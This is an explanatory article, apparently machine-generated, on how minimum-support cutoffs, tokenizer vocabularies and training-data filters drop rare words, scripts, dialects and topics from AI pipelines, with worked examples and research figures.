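# Minimum-support cutoffs and the loss of rare cases in AI pipelines

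## What is a minimum-support cutoff, and why do AI pipelines use one?

A minimum-support cutoff is a rule that keeps an item only if its support, the number or share of records in which it occurs, is high enough. The item may be a word in a vocabulary, a document in a training set, a part of a trained model or a group of users in a report. Items below the cutoff are removed or merged with others. Developers of AI systems apply such rules, explicitly or in effect, at most of the stages between raw data and published results. The rules save memory and computing time and remove a lot of junk. They also affect the many rare cases in the tail of a distribution much more than the few common ones in its head.

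### Origins in association rule mining

The idea comes from retail. By the early 1990s, bar-code scanners let shops store each customer's purchases as a separate record. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) looked for rules in such records, for example that customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk. They attached two numbers to each rule. Confidence, the share of bread-and-butter buyers who also buy milk, measures how strong the rule is. Support, the share of all transactions that contain all three items, measures how much evidence the rule has.

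In the notation of Hahsler (2006), in *A Model-Based Frequency Constraint for Mining Associations from Transaction Data*, a database D holds |D| transactions, and freq(Z) of them contain every item in the set Z. Then

supp(Z) = freq(Z) / |D|,

and Z passes if supp(Z) ≥ σ, where σ is a minimum that the user picks.

The minimum makes the search possible. A shop with m products has 2^m possible sets of products, and Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that m can easily exceed 1,000 in a supermarket, so no program can keep a counter for every set. But adding an item to a set can never raise its support, because every basket that contains bread, butter and saffron also contains bread and saffron. If the support for bread and saffron together is below σ, the program can skip every larger set that contains both. The program never counts the sets it skips, so nobody can look up afterwards how close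 they came to σ.

*Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports* (Liu, Hsu and Ma, 1999) describes the rare item problem, which arises when items differ widely in frequency. A high minimum support misses rules about rare items, but a minimum low enough to find them also returns a huge number of rules that combine frequent items in every possible way. For example, supermarkets sell few food processors and cooking pans, but earn more on each one than on a loaf of bread. To learn that 60% of the people who buy a food processor also buy a cooking pan, an analyst may have to lower the minimum to 0.5% of transactions. At that level the program also returns a rule linking bread, cheese and milk to beer, which is useless because people buy all four so often that they will sometimes end up in the same basket.

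Analysts already had two workarounds, but Liu and colleagues found problems with both. One splits the data into blocks of common and rare items, each with its own threshold, which makes it hard to find rules that link common items to rare ones. The other combines related rare items into one artificial item that has enough support, but analysts can then no longer find rules about the individual items. Liu and colleagues instead proposed giving each item its own minimum support.

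Hahsler observed that most items in transaction data are infrequent, so the problem affects most of them. He also pointed out that a support cutoff assumes items matter in proportion to how often they occur. That assumption holds for sales volume but fails in a shop where a few rare, expensive goods bring in most of the earnings, because support doesn't account for an item's value or the consequences of missing it.

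### Four forms of cutoff

The simplest minimum-support cutoff is a threshold on count or share. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) on a billion words of news and discarded every word that occurred fewer than five times. Other projects have used much higher minimums. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) used a minimum of 1,000 occurrences on English Wikipedia. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, released word counts from a trillion words of web pages with a minimum of 200, and Google's *Chinese Web 5-gram Corpus Version 1* (2008) used the same minimum for Chinese.

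| Source | Text | Minimum count | The same as a share | Entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues | News, 1 billion words | 5 | 1 in 200 million | 692,000 |
| *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* | Wikipedia, 3.5 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 3.5 million | 60,265 |
| Franz and Brants | Web pages, 1.02 trillion | 200 | 1 in 5 billion | 13.6 million |
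| Google | Chinese web pages, 883 billion | 200 | 1 in 4.4 billion | 1.6 million |

A cutoff of 200 is about 25 times more lenient than a cutoff of five relative to the size of the text, even though the number is higher. As more text is added, a rare word will eventually pass a fixed count, but it will not pass a fixed share that is above the word's true frequency.

A score threshold can have the same effect without any explicit minimum count. Mikolov and colleagues also wanted to treat phrases such as "New York Times" as single units, and they scored each pair of neighbouring words by

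score = (count of the pair − δ) / (count of the first word × count of the second word),

keeping the pairs that scored above a threshold. Without the discount δ, two words that each occur once, side by side, would get the highest possible score of 1, so the discount does useful work. But with δ at 5, say, a pair that occurs five times scores zero, even if neither word ever appears without the other.

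A capacity limit keeps a fixed number of the most common items and drops the rest, however often they occur. *Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) kept the 65,536 most frequent words of each text collection because a 16-bit number has only that many possible values. The choice of which items to keep at the boundary can be arbitrary. In one example from *Preprocessing data*, a guide to the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, three categories with ten records each are tied for one remaining place, and the software chooses by the order of their names.

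The last form occurs when the sample is too small to contain the case, so no rule is needed to exclude it. Hahsler's model included items that were available but never sold during the period the database covered. A shop can count these by subtracting the number of products sold from the number in its catalogue. There is no catalogue of everything people may ask of a language model, so this form is the hardest to notice.

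### What happens below the line

A pipeline can also replace items that fall below the cutoff instead of deleting them. In its Chinese data, Google deleted word sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times, but replaced single words that occurred fewer than 200 times with one shared marker for "unknown word". The replacement preserves the length of each sentence and the total word count, but makes the rare words indistinguishable from one another.

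scikit-learn gives a small example of such merging. A dataset has 20 cats, 10 rabbits, 5 dogs and 3 snakes. With a minimum of six, dogs and snakes receive the same code. Suppose a developer then trains a model on this data to predict bites. It can learn only one rate for both animals, and the dogs outweigh the snakes five to three. The software does keep a list of the categories it merged, so the developer can find out that snakes were among them. The encoded data no longer show which records were snakes.

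A pipeline needs a default treatment for cases that turn up later but never occurred in the training data. In the same example, a dragon, absent from the training data, can get the code that dogs and snakes share. If there is no merged category, scikit-learn can encode it as a row of zeros. Either way, the program runs without an error. Many language models instead split rare words into shorter pieces that are common enough to have their own entries. This preserves the word but makes its encoding longer and more awkward.

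### Why developers use cutoffs

There is a good statistical reason for a cutoff, which is that small counts give unreliable estimates. If a word's count varies as random counts usually do, its typical error is about the square root of the count. That is 45% of the count for a word seen five times and 7% for a word seen 200 times. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) gives a rule of thumb for choosing a threshold x: "If I saw a word x-1 times, would I trust its probability?" It settles on a threshold of three and adds that the exact number is unimportant.

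Harder tasks need more data. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* sets a minimum of 1,000 occurrences per word because its method estimates how often each word occurs near every other word. A word with 1,000 occurrences has something like 10,000 neighbours, spread over a vocabulary of 60,265, so most of its pair counts are zero or close to it. The paper describes the data for rarer words as too noisy to give good vectors. It also cites memory limits, since even the reduced vocabulary yields 3.6 billion ordered pairs.

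Saving computing resources matters most in commercial systems. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that learns a separate vector for each user ID and video ID. Popular IDs may occur millions of times and unpopular ones no more than ten. Storing a vector for every new ID would soon exhaust the memory, so the system adds an ID only after it has occurred a set number of times and removes it after a period of inactivity. Liu and colleagues argued that this doesn't reduce quality, because the model has too little data on rare IDs to learn anything useful about them.

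That may well be true of the quality they measured. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, and an ID with ten occurrences among millions has almost no effect on it. Their experiments addressed other questions, such as what happens when two IDs share a vector, so the claim about rare IDs is based on what the engineers had observed in production.

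Another reason to use a cutoff is privacy. A figure that describes one or two people may reveal who they are, so publishers of statistics withhold figures for small groups even when the numbers are accurate.

Different reasons justify different cutoffs. Unreliable estimates are a fair reason to ignore a word seen twice. A minimum of 200 is more likely meant to keep files small, because the frequency of a word seen nearly that often is already known fairly well. Unreliable estimates can also be handled without a cutoff. scikit-learn offers an encoder that replaces each category with its average outcome, blended with the average for the whole dataset. The category's own average gets the weight n / (m + n), where n is its number of records and m is a smoothing factor. With m at 8, the 20 cats would get a weight of 0.71 on their own average and the three snakes 0.27. The snakes' value would move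 most of the way to the overall average, but they would remain distinct from the dogs.

Rarity does not imply low value either. Mikolov and colleagues discarded words with fewer than five occurrences, but they also noted that very common words such as "the" usually carry less information than rare ones, so they removed some occurrences of common words at random. In one comparison, this cut training time from 38 minutes to 14 with no loss of accuracy, and they reported better vectors for the less frequent words.

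### A worked example

Suppose that some kind of case occurs once in 5,000 records. A developer draws 10,000 records and keeps only the kinds of case that occur at least five times. The expected count is 10,000 / 5,000 = 2. If the records are independent, the actual count closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events and the one from which Hahsler built his account of shop sales. With an expected count of λ, the probability of exactly k occurrences is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. For λ = 2 this gives:

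| Occurrences in the sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 13.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 5.3% |

The case falls below the cutoff about 95% of the time.

Suppose there are 100 such kinds of case, each equally rare. Together they make up 2% of the data, or about 200 of the 10,000 records. On average, about 95 of the 100 kinds are missing from the cleaned data. About 14 never entered the sample, and the cutoff removes the other 81. The remaining five or so survive by luck. They average 5.4 records each instead of the two expected from their true frequency, so the cleaned data make them look almost three times as common as they are.

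These losses barely lower an average score. A model that fails on all 95 lost kinds but is perfect on everything else still gets about 98% of cases right.

A larger sample helps if the cutoff is a fixed count. With about 46,000 records, the developer would keep any given kind 95% of the time. If the cutoff is instead a share of the sample, five in 10,000, more data makes each kind more likely to be dropped. In a sample of 100,000, the cutoff rises to 50 occurrences, but the expected count is only 20, so the kind is practically certain to be dropped.

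In real data, rare cases often come in clusters. An unusual word that one author uses six times will pass a cutoff of five, even if all six uses are in the same document. Counting documents instead of occurrences would exclude it.

### Where cutoffs enter an AI pipeline

A language model passes through several stages at which rare cases can drop out. Tokenizing splits text into tokens, often parts of words, drawn from a vocabulary of fixed size. Filtering discards documents that fail tests of quality, language or safety. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the remaining text, in which most examples are of common patterns. Pruning removes weights, layers or other parts that seem to contribute little, often as measured on a small sample of text. During interpretation, researchers try to work out what the model's internal activity represents, using tools that may leave out whatever is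 seldom active. Evaluation tests the model on a limited number of cases. Reporting publishes results or usage figures, usually only for groups above a certain size.

A loss at an early stage can go unnoticed at later ones. If the developer in the example sets aside part of the cleaned data as a test set, the test will also lack the 95 missing kinds of case, and the model's score will not reflect how it handles them. Each becomes a blind spot, meaning a kind of case that can occur in use but that the developer's data, tools or tests cannot show.

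## How do tokenizers treat rare words and scripts?

A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer replaces each token in a text with its number in the vocabulary. In many systems of the early 2010s, the vocabulary was a list of whole words, and all words below a minimum count shared one number meaning "unknown", like the rare words in Google's Chinese data. If neither "colchicine" nor "methotrexate" reaches the minimum, "She took colchicine" and "She took methotrexate" become the same three numbers, and further training cannot teach the model to tell the two drugs apart.

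*MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) calls a vocabulary closed if it cannot represent every string. An open vocabulary can represent any string, usually by building rare words out of smaller pieces. Most current models have open vocabularies. One exception is Tucano, a Brazilian model whose tokenizer replaces up to half of a text in a non-Latin script with its unknown token (Câmara, 2026, *Inherited Weights*). This can make the tokenizer look efficient, because a long stretch of text may turn into one token, so Câmara excluded these cases when comparing token counts.

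Unknown tokens may also explain an odd result in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 19 times as many tokens as English with the GPT-2 and GPT-3 tokenizer, but less than half as many as English with the tokenizer of BERT Multilingual, an older Google model. Shan is not among the roughly 100 languages Google built BERT Multilingual for, so the tokenizer probably discarded much of the text by replacing it with unknown tokens.

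### How byte-pair encoding fills a vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and joins them into longer tokens. The training program counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025, *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*). Each merge shortens the text, so the procedure is a step-by-step search for good compression.

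In a tiny example corpus, "cat" occurs ten times, "hat" five times, "cart" four times and "yak" once. These words use seven different letters, so a vocabulary with ten places has room for three merges.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | cat | hat | cart | yak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | c a t | h a t | c a r t | y a k |
| 1 | a + t | 15 | c at | h at | c a r t | y a k |
| 2 | c + at | 10 | cat | h at | c a r t | y a k |
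| 3 | h + at | 5 | cat | hat | c a r t | y a k |

The corpus shrinks from 64 tokens to 34. All of the saving comes from the two most common words, while "cart" and "yak" remain split into single letters. Nobody set a minimum count, but the last merge had a count of five, and "cart" was left out with a count of four. The vocabulary size therefore acts as a capacity limit. "Yak" would not become a token until the eighth merge.

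More text of the same kind would not help. Doubling the corpus would double every count, and the tokenizer would still choose the same three merges, because it selects strings by their share of the text compared with the other candidates. Real vocabularies are much larger, typically between 32,000 and 262,000 entries, but those entries are shared among all the languages, programming languages and specialist subjects in the training text.

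After the third merge in the example, "at" is still in the vocabulary, but it no longer occurs in the text as a separate token.

### Character coverage and byte fallback

BPE can only merge characters in its starting alphabet, which can have its own cutoff. SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer library, has a character coverage setting that defaults to 0.9995. At that setting, it keeps the most common characters that together make up 99.95% of the text and drops the rest. A script that makes up less than 0.05% of a large multilingual corpus could therefore lose all its letters.

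Byte fallback solves this problem by giving the tokenizer a token for each of the 256 possible byte values. Computers store each character as one to four bytes, so the tokenizer can write any character, even one that never occurred in its training text. A Latin letter takes one byte and a letter of the Amharic script takes three, so a five-letter Amharic word can take up to 15 tokens if the vocabulary contains none of its letters. Many other tokenizers, including GPT-2's, use bytes as the starting alphabet, which has the same effect.

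A tokenizer that has a token for every byte doesn't delete anything, but tokens for some bytes can be missing. Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, lacks a token for one byte that valid text can contain. The tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

### What the extra pieces cost

Longer token sequences cost users more money, since most providers charge by the token. They also take longer to process and use more of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Researchers compare token counts across languages using parallel texts, which have the same content in every language. The tokenization premium is the number of tokens in one language's version of a text divided by the number in the English version.

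Câmara calculated it for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven tokenizers. The table compares the tokenizer of Pythia, a research model from 2023, with the one OpenAI introduced in 2024 for GPT-4o and has kept for later models.

| Language | Pythia (2023) | OpenAI (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 10.02 | 6.76 |
| Tamil | 9.71 | 2.31 |
| Bengali | 6.90 | 1.69 |
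| Hindi | 5.55 | 1.53 |
| Yoruba | 5.46 | 3.14 |
| Guarani | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Swahili | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| Spanish | 1.68 | 1.23 |

India's widely spoken languages gained the most. Amharic still needs almost seven times as many tokens as English. Small differences in such tables mean little, because two Portuguese translations of the Declaration gave premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer. Câmara founded a company that is developing its own tokenizer, but anyone can repeat the counts because the text and tokenizers are public.

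How developers allocate the vocabulary seems to matter more than how large it is. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports a premium of 5.04 for Marathi with GPT-4's tokenizer, which has about 100,000 entries. The premium is 1.07 with Sarvam-1, an Indian model with only 68,000 entries. However, the entries that Sarvam-1 uses for Indian scripts leave fewer for other text. Its premium for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, is 1.49, compared with 1.36 for GPT-4.

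Script only partly explains why some languages need more tokens than others. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* reports that Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, needs far fewer tokens in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script. Yet Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, had the highest premium of the languages that *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) tested with GPT-4o's tokenizer. That paper points to accent marks and the mix of training text as further causes.

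*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that GPT-5's tokenizer uses a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word for African languages as for English. The highest ratio is 8.92, for text in N'Ko, a West African script, so a context window holds only about 11% as much N'Ko text as English text. Comparing tokens per word rather than per sentence probably overstates the disadvantage for languages such as Zulu, where one long word can express as much as several English ones.

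The effect on accuracy is harder to establish. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a finding by Lundin and colleagues that, across 16 African languages, more tokens per word predict lower accuracy. But languages with few vocabulary entries usually have little training text too, and either could explain the errors.

### Under-trained tokens

The opposite failure affects strings that are in the vocabulary but rarely occur in the model's own training data. Developers usually train the tokenizer first, on a smaller collection of text, and some reuse an earlier model's tokenizer. The model can learn a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, only from text in which the token occurs. Without such text, the token stays under-trained. Researchers also call these tokens glitch tokens because they can cause strange output.

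The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found the token to be under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but learned from other data, and not in GPT-2 itself. The same pattern appears in GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokenizer that was trained on the same dataset as GPT-NeoX. Of the tokens that looked most suspicious, Land and Bartolo confirmed about 1% as under-trained in GPT-NeoX and about 18% in OLMo.

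Researchers find suspicious tokens by examining their embeddings. Many developers train with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If a token occurs in the training text, training keeps adjusting its embedding and counteracts the pull. The embedding of a token that never occurs keeps shrinking, so a very small embedding suggests that the token was missing from the training text.

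Some models use the same embeddings for reading and writing, and there the direction is a better guide. At every step, training makes the wrong next tokens less likely. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed the same way. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens that they know to be unused, which gives a reference u, and compute for each embedding e the cosine distance

1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

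A value near zero means that the token points in the same direction as the unused ones.

In the last step, Land and Bartolo prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%. To check how many they miss by testing only the top 2%, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo and found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%. In most models, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

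In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) found a glitch token in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from its output weights alone, without prompting the model. Users already knew about this token, so it is unclear how well the method would find new ones.

Many under-trained tokens are leftovers from merging, like "at" in the cat-and-hat corpus. GPT-2 has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", which almost never occurs without "Fan" after it. Other under-trained tokens come from a single document. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2 to one file that repeats a misspelled "Lorem ipsum" placeholder to show how long a Java variable name can be. BPE counts occurrences rather than documents, so one repetitive file can contain enough of them to create a token.

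Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, sorted the most suspicious 2% of tokens in three code models by type:

| Type of token | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | CodeGemma 7B | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin words or characters | 92.9% | 60.9% | 2.6% |
| Names of variables and functions | 0.1% | 1.2% | 44.0% |
| Other Latin words | 2.2% | 10.6% | 33.3% |
| Punctuation | 4.1% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
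| Everything else | 0.7% | 17.0% | 7.8% |

Qwen and CodeGemma have large multilingual vocabularies, while StarCoder2 has a small one with few non-Latin tokens. A small vocabulary splits rare scripts into many pieces, and a large one may give them tokens that the model hardly learns. The figures cover tokens that are only suspected of being poorly learned, since Chizhov and colleagues did not test these particular tokens by prompting.

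*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates, classifying between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens in ten models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Its definition is much broader, since a token qualifies if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model may well use a word correctly without knowing how many letters it has, so most of these tokens are probably not rare in the training data.

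Such failures can still matter in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library for websites. A model described the library correctly when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, but described a game about building forts when the space was removed. Across five models, 71% of sampled glitch tokens caused at least one error when the models had to answer a question about the string, copy it or complete it in code.

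Rare tokens also turn up in computer-generated prompts. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied gibberish-like prompts that a search program had adjusted token by token until they had nearly the same effect as a normal sentence. In the two models whose training data the researchers could check, these prompts relied more on rare tokens than normal sentences did. The researchers suggest that under-trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal, but they did not test this. Attackers use similar search methods, so rare inputs are also a security concern.

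### Repairs

Some fixes change which strings enter the vocabulary. Foroutan and colleagues changed only how BPE chooses each merge. Before each one, their program finds the language with the worst current compression on a small parallel text, then merges the most frequent pair in that language.

Suppose that "yak" in the toy corpus belonged to a second language, and that the program compared tokens per word. The first merge would still be "a + t". The first language would then average 2.4 tokens per word and the second three, so the second merge would be "y + a" and the third "c + at". "Yak" would take two tokens instead of three, "hat" would take two instead of one, and the whole corpus would take 38 tokens instead of 34.

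With 30 real languages and 128,000 places, overall compression showed no such loss. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all languages need the same number of tokens, fell from 0.064 to 0.007. Foroutan and colleagues also trained models with three billion parameters (adjustable weights), using a hybrid version that makes the first half of its merges in the ordinary way. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. Average accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the standard error.

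This makes a large loss of quality unlikely. It also gives no sign that fairer tokenization makes a model more accurate in rarer languages, which we might expect if long token sequences were the main cause of the errors Lundin and colleagues observed. But the test was weak, because token counts for equivalent text were already fairly even across these 30 languages, and in some languages, such as Bengali, the models scored close to chance with either tokenizer.

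Rana and colleagues instead set a vocabulary budget for each script, much as some data filters set a threshold for each language, and chose the mix of training text to match. Their tokenizer uses 1.65 tokens per word for Oriya, an Indian language, compared with 10.51 for Llama 4's. In trained models, they report 44% higher processing speed than with Llama 4's tokenizer and similar benchmark results.

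Chizhov and colleagues went after strings that are common in only one place. Their version of BPE, for code, picks the pair with the highest value of

F × log R × L,

where F is the pair's count, R the number of code repositories that contain it and L the number of programming languages. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a pair from a single repository scores nothing however often it occurs. They trained small models with 100 million parameters and tested the 646 most suspicious tokens in each. With ordinary BPE, 640 of them were under-trained, and with the new score only 44 were. Compression improved slightly.

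This repair is itself a kind of support cutoff, but it counts sources instead of occurrences. It frees places in the vocabulary for more widely useful strings. The number of tokens that occurred in a test set of newer code rose from 29,240 to 31,567. The models were too small for programming tasks, so Chizhov and colleagues tested them only on whether they could repeat a token. They advise against using the factor L for natural languages. It would favour strings that many languages share, and most words in a rare script belong to only one or two languages.

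*MinGram* (Land, 2026) removes tokens left over from merging. It first trains a BPE vocabulary that is 15% too large. It then splits the training text into as few tokens as possible, counts how often it uses each one, and deletes the least used. In the cat-and-hat corpus, "at" would have a count of zero and be deleted first. Land trained 20 English models with each of nine tokenizers and counted the tokens that occurred less than once in ten million. BPE had 172 and MinGram had nine. The MinGram models also predicted text better, by about 0.2%. Having fewer rare tokens may not be the reason, since another tokenizer left 98 of them and came within 0.04% of MinGram.

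All of these methods require a new tokenizer, and so usually a newly trained model. Tang and colleagues looked for a fix that works on models already trained. Deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens did more harm than good. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer can no longer build the token "Infrastructure", which had worked well. In Qwen3.8, the share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7% after the deletions.

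The proposed fix, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces each known glitch token in the input with a sequence of shorter tokens that spells the same string. It tries several sequences for each glitch token and keeps the one the model handles best. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens across the ten models. Other tokens cannot get worse when they occur alone, because GlitchPatch never changes them. On the question, copying and code tasks, average accuracy rose from 45% to 68%. The models also gave fewer unsafe answers to harmful requests that contained glitch tokens.

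The repair thus makes sequences slightly longer, as they already are for rare scripts, but it uses pieces that the model has learned properly. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 are too short to split further, so the repair cannot fix them. Developers also have to repeat the search, which takes up to two hours on eight graphics processors, whenever they retrain the model.

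## What do data filters remove from training text?

A data filter removes whole documents, so the model never learns from them, whereas a tokenizer can usually still spell out a rare word in small pieces. Most training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of it is spam, product lists and repeated text, so developers keep only a small part.

Whether a filter harms a group depends on what share of the group's text it removes, whether the trained model handles the group worse as a result, and whether the removed text was worth having. Most studies measure only the share removed.

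### How the filters work

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), C4's filters drop lines that have fewer than three words or lack closing punctuation. They also drop every document that has fewer than five sentences or contains any word from a blocklist of obscene and sexual terms.

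C4 also uses a language identifier, a small program that estimates how likely a text is to be in a given language. It keeps only documents rated at least 99% likely to be English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists much lower cutoffs for other collections that use a different identifier, such as 65% for RefinedWeb and 50% for the training data of Meta's LLaMA.

Many later pipelines use rules from Gopher, a DeepMind model. One requires a document to contain at least two occurrences of very common English words such as "the" and "with". Another rejects documents in which repeated lines or phrases take up too much of the text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl several filters leave:

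| Filter | Share of text left |
|---|---|
| Common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | 45.3% |
| English identification | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The quality classifier in the last row is a model that scores documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers train the classifier to distinguish a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages, then keep a fixed percentage of the web pages, choosing those most like the reference set. For GPT-3, OpenAI's reference set included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. For FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection, a large language model instead rated a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5. A much smaller model learned to imitate those ratings, and pages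 needed a score of at least 3 to be kept.

### How a quality score becomes a frequency cutoff

None of these filters sets a minimum count for a dialect or a subject, but a score can have the same effect. The clearest case is a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The CCNet pipeline trains a simple model on Wikipedia and uses it to score web pages. If the model gives the n words of a page the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

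(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If every word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the sentence has a perplexity of 1,000. Replacing two of the words with dialect spellings that hardly occur in Wikipedia, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, raises the perplexity to about 6,300. A cutoff anywhere between the two values would keep the first version and drop the second. This is a minimum-support cutoff in which the support comes from Wikipedia, so the spellings count as rare even if they are common on the web.

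A classifier compares a reference set with the web, so rarity alone does not lower a page's score. In a simple version, each word's weight is the natural logarithm of its frequency in the reference set divided by its frequency on the web. A word that is 20 times as common on the web gets a weight of −3, while a word that is equally rare in both gets zero. A page full of words the classifier has never seen would score in the middle. That score is too low if developers keep only the top 10% of pages, as in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), because a page then needs words that are more typical of the reference set than of the web.

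A page's writing style can affect whether a classifier accepts it. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information the same. The average score rose with all three classifiers they tested. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, it rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages changed from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The rewriting may also have changed some of the content, so these figures only approximate the effect of style.

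### Which groups lose text

To measure how C4's blocklist affected different dialects, Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the blocklist. They used a classifier trained on tweets to guess each document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

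The blocklist removes any document that contains even one listed word, so longer documents are more likely to be removed. It cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained.

Newer pipelines rely more on trained classifiers. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on African American Language, their term for the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They took more than 200,000 documents from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection. The same tweet-based classifier had rated half of them at least 80% likely to be African American-aligned and the other half at least 80% likely to be White-aligned.

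The filters use different scales, so Deas and colleagues converted each filter's scores to standard deviations from its average. They also reversed the perplexity scores so that a higher score always meant a text was more likely to be kept. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American texts a lower average score. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference set.

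These are differences in average scores. The number of documents lost depends on the cutoff, and a small difference in scores matters more when the filter is stricter. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and one group averages half a standard deviation below another. A filter that removes the lowest 10% of the higher-scoring group removes 22% of the other. A filter that keeps only the top 10% of the higher-scoring group keeps 3.7% of the other, and one that keeps only the top 2% keeps 0.5% of the other.

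In the collections that Deas and colleagues examined, a classifier labelled 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu as African American Language. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that passes an educational filter.

Differences in text length and unreliable dialect labels may distort the comparison of the 16 filters. The African American texts were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that almost all model-based filters give longer pages higher scores. To check the labels, three native speakers read 1,054 C4 texts that the dialect classifier had labelled as African American Language. Among those it rated at least 90% likely to be in the dialect, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter arguably should remove. Such lists may also explain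 the Wikipedia exceptions, because Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-based classifier favours pages about music. The blocklist figures depend on the same dialect classifier.

Deas and colleagues therefore ran a second test on texts of known origin: conversation transcripts, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. The filters do not seem to reject everything in the dialect, but natural conversation is rarely published online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect representation more than the filters do.

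Lucy and colleagues used website owners' descriptions of themselves to study what filters remove. They collected "about" pages from 10.3 million sites, extracted occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. With a copy of GPT-3's classifier, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top 10% would keep 38% of news correspondents' pages. The classifier seems to have learned which subjects its reference set covers.

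The researchers had expected filters to favour the more polished pages of organisations, but nearly all of the filters favoured pages by individuals, even on the same topic. They also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. Location did affect the results of language identifiers. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, partly because more of the Eastern Asian pages included unfamiliar names or text in a second language.

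### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

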